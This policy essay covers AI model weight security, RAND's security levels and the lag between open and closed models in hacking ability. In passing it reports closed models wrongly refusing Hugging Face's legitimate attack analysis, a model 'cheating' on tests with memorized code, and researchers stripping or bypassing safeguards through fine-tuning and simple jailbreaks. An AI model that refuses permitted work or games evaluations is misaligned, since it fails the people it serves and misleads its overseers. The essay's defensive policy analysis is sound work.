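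*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes part of this argument, citing research that removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through a service that let customers train it further. Restricting the publication of weights would therefore still leave one way to remove safeguards. However, a company that sells such a service can inspect the training data, close an account or end the service, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy.

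### Private weights can still be stolen

People who favour protected weights often treat two claims as one: that developers should not publish the weights of some models, and that they must guard unpublished weights against theft. A company can easily act on the first and neglect the second. For example, it might keep its weights private to protect its income but guard them no better than its other trade secrets.

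Keeping weights private achieves little if someone can steal them. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, just like someone who downloads a published model. Theft is worse than publication in one respect, because defenders can test their systems against a public model but may not know that a stolen one exists. But a government that stole a model would have good reasons not to share it, so fewer criminals would get it than if it were published.

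The weights of a Meta model leaked in 2023 and those of a Mistral model leaked in 2024, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND explained that thieves would want weights more than anything else a developer owns because running a model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The best models now cost far more to train, so a thief would save far more.

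### RAND's five security levels

RAND made these points in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that most discussions of the subject now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. They estimated how likely each of five grades of attacker was to succeed with each method against a company with only basic security. For example, according to RAND's summary of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

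Those odds are for one operation. If an attacker had a 20% chance each time and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

RAND matched each grade of attacker with a security level (SL) designed to stop it. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
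| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; a second login check besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
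| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network for most storage; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because weights are so large. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 1.1-terabyte file, about the size of Ergo's weights, in two and a half hours. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take about three and a half years. But a service with millions of customers sends out text much faster than that, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the limit would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use.

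The extra layers are there in case some defences fail. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would reduce the chance of success to 25%, four to about 6% and eight to about 0.4%. This assumes the layers are independent. One bribed administrator who controls several of them could undo most of the benefit.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but much less about the higher ones. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

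### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

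Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August risk report. It said that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

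The August report also described an incident of roughly the kind that SL3 should prevent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes.

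Developers have often planned weaker security than their own warnings imply they need. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, compared the commitments that companies had made by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blames two incentives for these weak commitments. A company bears only a small part of the harm that a stolen model could do, and one that spends heavily on security risks falling behind competitors that don't.

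SL3, at least, is achievable. In August 2026 RAND published a detailed standard for it, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, with 262 security controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND expects a company to need six to 12 months to put them in place. A company that started immediately would finish between February and August 2027, but would still be exposed to the state hackers who worry Rosen.

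### What the highest level would cost

Work on SL5 has begun, mostly outside government. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls, far fewer than RAND's 262, because it concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies must plan years ahead. The task force aims for state-proof security by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

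Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, they would cost 2,000 times CAISI's present annual appropriation. Nevo doesn't break the figure down, but much of it would presumably pay for chips and power that the companies would need anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much lower. Nevo would test the idea before anyone committed the full sum, starting with a feasibility study and small prototypes that could run models but not train them.

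The delays that security work causes may matter more to the companies. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the Financial Times story. Six weeks is about half the lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight model. A longer delay could erase the lead that the security was meant to protect, unless competitors also slowed down.

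SL5 might also change how companies train models. The largest training runs can use several data centres that exchange huge amounts of data. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* says that if nobody can secure those connections, staff would have to carry the data between sites on physical drives, which could rule out this kind of training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work on an office network may not keep up with the volume of data within even one AI data centre. An operator who suspects a break-in must also decide whether to stop expensive computers while staff investigate.

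### What governments can add

The US government has so far contributed mainly guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026, covers the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. Tomlinson works at CAISI, and the draft carries out part of the AI Action Plan, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. At a workshop that month, NIST put the SL5 Task Force, RAND and CAISI in the same session on standards (NIST, 2026).

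Companies don't have to follow any of these documents. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the White House and the NSA, told the Financial Times that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and that work would be a natural starting point for such a requirement.

Governments could also supply things that companies can't buy. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal models and what methods those groups use, but much of that information is secret, so company staff need security clearances to see it. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods a hostile state would use, and to make the owners fix the weaknesses these attacks reveal. This would probably do more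 than another guidance document, because RAND's experts warned that the best state hackers use methods that most security professionals have never seen. It would also give the agencies detailed knowledge of how to break into American AI companies.

Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) for moving quickly and treating developers of potentially superintelligent systems like "strategic national assets". Secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months, so the government will start too late if it waits for proof that a model is worth stealing.

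### Can a published model stay safe?

The case for keeping weights private would be weaker if developers could build safeguards that kept working after the weights were released. AISI has helped fund research on such safeguards through its staff. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked with the nonprofit EleutherAI to test the idea that a model can't provide information it never learned.

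The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", which left more than 90% of the documents unflagged. The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

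The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the main alternative.

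The filter did not stop the models from using supplied information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summaries. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, helped limit the use of supplied text. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

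O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is limited. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used in the models' original training, and an attacker who can train on that many can probably train on more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing, since the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, about 1/160 the size of Amazon's Ergo, and the tests measured harmless knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make one.

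Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that they could erase most of the filtered model's advantage with little effort. If they are right, a filtered model still lacks the filtered-out information at release, but filtering does much less to prevent someone from restoring it later.

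Other researchers are trying to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it away from medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Their model had only one billion weights, and they used ordinary medicine as a substitute for dangerous biology.

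Filtering training data is most likely to work on specialised knowledge. It does little to stop a model from producing abuse, which takes no expertise. Hacking is harder still, because a model that can find flaws for a defender has learned most of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and also cite a study in which filtering had no useful effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even among specialised biology models, the results are mixed. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and related organisms, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training can improve some of the abilities this was meant to limit.

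For now, a developer can't safely assume that a published model will keep its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that, before releasing a model, developers test the worst that altered versions of it could do. CAISI or AISI could run such tests if developers shared their models in advance.

### The price of secrecy

Critics object that strong protection would concentrate power. Few companies could afford SL5, and the data centres Nevo proposes would be government-owned and open only to vetted people. A small group of executives and officials would control the most capable models, with little outside pressure on how they used them. Supporters can reply that a company that guards its weights can still sell access widely, but this only partly answers the objection.

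Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and every independent evaluator adds another possible leak. Evaluators can partly avoid this conflict by running experiments through software that never lets them copy the weights, though the company still decides what outsiders may do with its models.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused to help because their safeguards wrongly classified the work as hacking, CBS News reported. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A developer could solve this by giving known security teams fewer restrictions, but a victim may not have time to apply for this access during an attack.

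Guarding the weights also doesn't stop competitors from copying a model's abilities in other ways. Training methods can leak in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. Competitors can also train their models on a better model's answers. American companies try to block this, but foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Neither approach produces an exact copy, and both take more work than stealing the weights.

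The hardest objection to answer is that developers in other countries may publish equally capable models. American law can't stop Moonshot from releasing its weights. In early December 2026, a thief who stole the best American model would have gained about three months on someone who waited for the next Chinese release.

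## How advancing capability changes the argument over weights

The three-month lead that a thief would gain by stealing the best American model is a single measurement from one day. The lead is longer in some fields, and it changes whenever a developer releases a better model. The argument over weights depends on that lead, as well as on how dangerous the best models are, how quickly defenders fix their systems, and whether safeguards survive release. Someone who supported publishing the best weights in 2024 could oppose it in 2026 on the same principles, and support it again once defences had improved.

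### Measuring the lag

Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag between closed and open models had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops.

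The lag at release has gone up and down since 2024, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, China was about three months behind when Kimi K3 appeared in July, although Alberto declared in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that it was now "zero months" behind.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be about twice as long. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

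Much of the difference between three months and six or seven probably comes from what was measured. Epoch AI has also measured general ability, and that result is much closer to Raschka's. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The dates matter too, because Lee and Barry published their estimate on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public could use. Including earlier releases to selected customers would make the lag longer.

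Estimates vary even for a single model. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

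The measured gap between open and closed models can also depend on the kind of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the previous version, with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven months behind on the network attacks, which require a model to sustain a plan over dozens of steps. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

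Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since a model may have seen the answers during training. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks but eight to ten on the private ones. The security firm Irregular also hid flaws in open-source software for GLM-5.3 to find. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had made some use of memorized code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models did this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. But the scores may overstate how well both kinds of model find flaws in unfamiliar code.

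| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best at each date | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these estimates assume that someone can run the open model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model takes at least eight of Nvidia's high-end chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* in Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top of the index. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. A criminal group that can rent servers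 may therefore get a given ability several months before a lone hacker with a gaming PC.

### Will the lag disappear?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that imply it could. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time. It put the lag at 4.4 months, at which point closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the time until open models catch up is:

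0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Counting from September 2026, that would be about August 2027. But a small error in either doubling time would shift the date considerably, and other measurements differ on the direction. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

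Forecasts that open models are about to catch up have a poor record. Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka happened to measure the lag that day, and it was 93 days. After AISI published its results, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni told NDTV, in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that "soon there won't be a gap at all". AISI was uncertain whether the gap would change.

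Nathan Lambert, who builds and promotes open models, argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that their long-term future is "more of an economics question" than one of ability. Developers need revenue to train the next model, and that revenue is harder to earn when anyone can run the current one for free.

The danger from open models would grow even if they stayed the same number of months behind closed ones. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as closed models can. If both trends continue, that ratio will stay the same, but the attacks that anyone can run for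 free will keep getting longer. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" even though he estimated that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before.

### What defenders can do in six months

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0 and an open model matches it in month 6. Defenders who can use the closed model have six months to find and fix what it could attack. If they need longer, they are exposed for the rest of the time:

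exposed time = time defenders need − lag

If the lag is longer than the time they need, the exposed time is zero.

Six months is plenty of time to install an existing fix, which takes the British government about eight days. Finding flaws takes longer, but a well-staffed developer can find and fix many in six months. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the techniques Mozilla's staff developed for directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation that had the model but not such staff would have fixed far fewer flaws.

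The flaws found in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, are a harder case. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The fixes came six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly eight weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 could have found the same flaws, anyone who downloaded it had almost two months to exploit them before a fix existed. Nobody has shown that it could, and the auditors may have needed newer models than Mythos Preview. But both flaws were still unfixed when the head start ended.

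Biological defences take even longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast because vaccines and drugs normally take years. The table compares these times with lags of three, six and 12 months, using an assumed five years for an ordinary vaccine or drug.

| Defensive work | Time needed | Exposed at a 3-month lag | Exposed at a 6-month lag | Exposed at a 12-month lag |
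|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing fix | 8 days | None | None | None |
| Finding and fixing flaws, as with PHP | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | None |
| A vaccine at Covid-19 speed | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months | None |
| An ordinary vaccine or drug | 60 months | 57 months | 54 months | 48 months |

For software, a lag of 12 months rather than three can decide whether defenders finish in time, but delay beyond the time they need does little against that particular danger. For biology, no plausible lag is long enough for ordinary drug development, but fewer people have the ability during each added month. The 12-month column is also too optimistic about vaccines, because scientists can't start on one until they know which pathogen to expect. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as disease surveillance, masks and screening of DNA orders, are more useful when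 warning is short.

Evidence about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is more limited for biology than for hacking. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

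### After a fix is published

Once a software developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes and from eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code was not available.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the October experiment with Firefox, which showed that open models can do some of this work too. For flaws of this kind, the lag is already over, and defenders have only the days between when a fix is published and when it is installed.

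In the PHP case, attacks began within five days. By 26 October they had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass attacks. An organisation that took eight days to install the fix would still have been exposed. Some site owners, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A news site can do that for a few hours without lasting harm, but a hospital may not be able to.

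### Did GLM-5.3 cause the predicted disaster?

The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a model like Mythos Preview becomes free to download. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin warned that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) looks back at this and similar warnings. In early October, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, since GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little visible effect.

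The PHP flaws and a run of other critical disclosures followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expects a costly period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

The events of October are weak evidence for either side. Defenders' audits uncovered the PHP flaws, so a rise in disclosures can mean that the defence is working. Criminals and spies don't announce the flaws they find, and may wait months before using them. An attack also takes several steps. Someone using one of the Firefox attacks would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Two months without a catastrophe shows that publishing a model this capable does not cause immediate collapse, but it is little evidence about the next level of capability. In Irregular's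 tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, The Straits Times reported.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to reduce the risk. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report bypassing them in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of its hacking tasks. Better refusals would not have helped much, because users can train them away. If filtering training data proved to be a lasting safeguard, the lag between open and closed models would matter far less in biology, since an open model could match a closed one in most subjects without becoming as dangerous.

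Price also matters, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. AISI spent about $85 on each long network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### A limit on what developers may publish

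Some people expect governments to allow open weights up to a certain level of ability and forbid them above it. NTIA kept this option open in 2024, and Narayan's advice not to release a system whose risks the developer can't control amounts to a voluntary version. Even Z.ai seems to accept that some models need more caution, since it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

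Regulators who limit the release of model weights must decide what to compare a model's danger with. If they judge each model against what people can already download, the limit rises every time a foreign developer publishes something stronger, and may never stop a release. If they use a fixed level of ability, they could forbid an American company from publishing a model weaker than one already available from China. For hacking, a fixed limit at GLM-5.3's level would come too late. A limit makes more sense for serious biological dangers, because defences take years and open models may not have reached the limit yet.

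The American AI Security Act, which would require an NSA review before release, is the closest the United States has come to such a limit since September. A related proposal would let a judge stop a dangerous model, but for open weights this would work only if the judge acted before publication. Neither measure would bind Moonshot or Z.ai in practice. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out, so delaying it for a 60-day review would have kept little from an attacker who already had Kimi K3.1 Pro.

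A limit would require more money for testing. Officials would need to know what level of capability is dangerous, and defend that judgement against a company that had spent heavily on the model. They would also have to test altered versions of the model. CAISI's $10 million would not cover much of this, particularly in biology, where a convincing test can require laboratory work.

### If other countries keep publishing

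Others think limits will fail because no government can control every developer. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, told organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, interprets this warning to mean the agencies had concluded that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users.

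David Sacks responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States could not risk excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought open models might make the government question whether to slow American companies with reviews before release, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Foreign competition is a reasonable objection to a slow review that leads to nothing, but a poor argument for skipping reviews altogether, because defenders learn from tests of closed models what to prepare for.

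This expectation implies spending more on defences. Britain's October 2026 Budget already favours them, with £295 million for its main cyber and biosecurity projects and £120 million for AISI. Spending on defences remains useful whoever publishes the next model, but it has to reach the organisations that are slowest to update their systems. GLM-5.3 made little difference to a browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates, but a local council running old software may need a contractor, replacement equipment and permission to take a service offline to protect itself.

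Defences also depend on the lag that this view tends to dismiss. If every developer published its best model as soon as it finished training, defenders and attackers would get it at the same time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues reported that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. So even a government that expects controls to eventually fail has a reason to keep them for a few months.

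### Staged release and trusted access

Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that the choice between open and closed weights may become a question of timing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during those two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and have not promised to publish the weights later. Both approaches give trusted users the model before everyone else.

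A two-week delay gives a prepared organisation enough time to install an existing fix, but it is far too short for a search like the PHP audits. In the table's six-month case, where PHP defenders were exposed for half a month, the delay would just about cover that period. With a three-month lag, they would still be exposed for three months. A developer could base the delay on how long the slowest important defenders need, and shorten it if they finish early. In biology this would mean waiting years, which amounts to not publishing.

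If CISA waits a month for a model and the lag is six months, it loses a sixth of its preparation time. The draft American bill would give maintainers of open-source software access to advanced models. This could help projects like PHP, whose code supports thousands of businesses that do not pay for its upkeep. The maintainers would also need people to check the models' reports, because a model can report possible flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them.

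The budget for trusted access would therefore go mostly on staff to vet users, watch for leaks and help small organisations use what they find. Governments would also have to decide whether foreign allies count as trusted, which Britain could not take for granted after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Trusted access would probably cost much less than new secure data centres, though neither government has published an estimate.

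### Weights as national security assets

Arnold and Nevo both expect, or at least want, governments to guard the most powerful weights much as they guard military secrets. The US government has already moved partway toward this by using export controls on Anthropic's models. The shorter the lag, the less a stolen model is worth, and at three months a hostile state might prefer to wait rather than steal one. But the public lag understates the value of what a company keeps on its servers because, as Raschka pointed out, developers may reach a given score with private models long before they release anything. Someone who stole an unreleased model would gain a lead equal to the public lag plus the time the company had held the model back.

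In the United States, the China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The case for this is reasonable, since CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and a hijacked agent inside a government department could leak files or damage records. But the bill would not reduce marginal risk, because criminals could still download the weights of models such as GLM-5.3 for free.

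If Chinese models were banned from government devices, agencies that want to run an open model privately would have to use an American one, and by Raschka's measure the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Government testers and cyber defenders would need an exception, because they have to run Chinese models to learn what attackers can do with them. The White House had already backed away from a wider ban on Chinese models. Britain seems to have made no comparable proposal since September, either on publishing weights or on using Chinese models.

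China could similarly stop its companies from publishing their models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but the lag behind new closed models would grow until a developer in another country published something better. At present that would probably be an American company, about six months behind. The lag that matters to Western defenders depends partly on Beijing's decisions and could double without any change in Western policy.

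Treating weights as national assets would be the most expensive option if it led to the secure data centres that Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. It would also not limit the abilities of models that are already published. Security at RAND's third level is easier to justify because companies can reach it within a year.

### What the lag means for the next budget

Tests of closed models also give governments early warning about open ones. With a six-month lag between the two, what a tester finds in a closed model today is a fair guide to what anyone may be able to download six months later. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released, so defenders could use it to understand a danger they already faced but not to prepare in advance. AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 therefore also deprived Britain of some of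 its warning about future open models.

Speed matters more when the lag is shorter. A 30-day test takes up a third of a three-month lag but only a twelfth of a 12-month one. With three months, CAISI would need staff and computing ready before a model arrived, and a way to tell software maintainers what it had found without waiting for a public report. Congress's habit of funding agencies months late is particularly damaging here. The stopgap negotiators were discussing in early December would run into late March, which is longer than the lag Raschka measured.

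If the lag is 12 months, governments could spend more on testing and protecting weights, because most software defenders would have time to act on the results. If it is three months, a larger share should go to defences that take a long time to build and to helping slow organisations install fixes. Biosecurity is worth funding in either case, since even a year's warning is too short to start from nothing.
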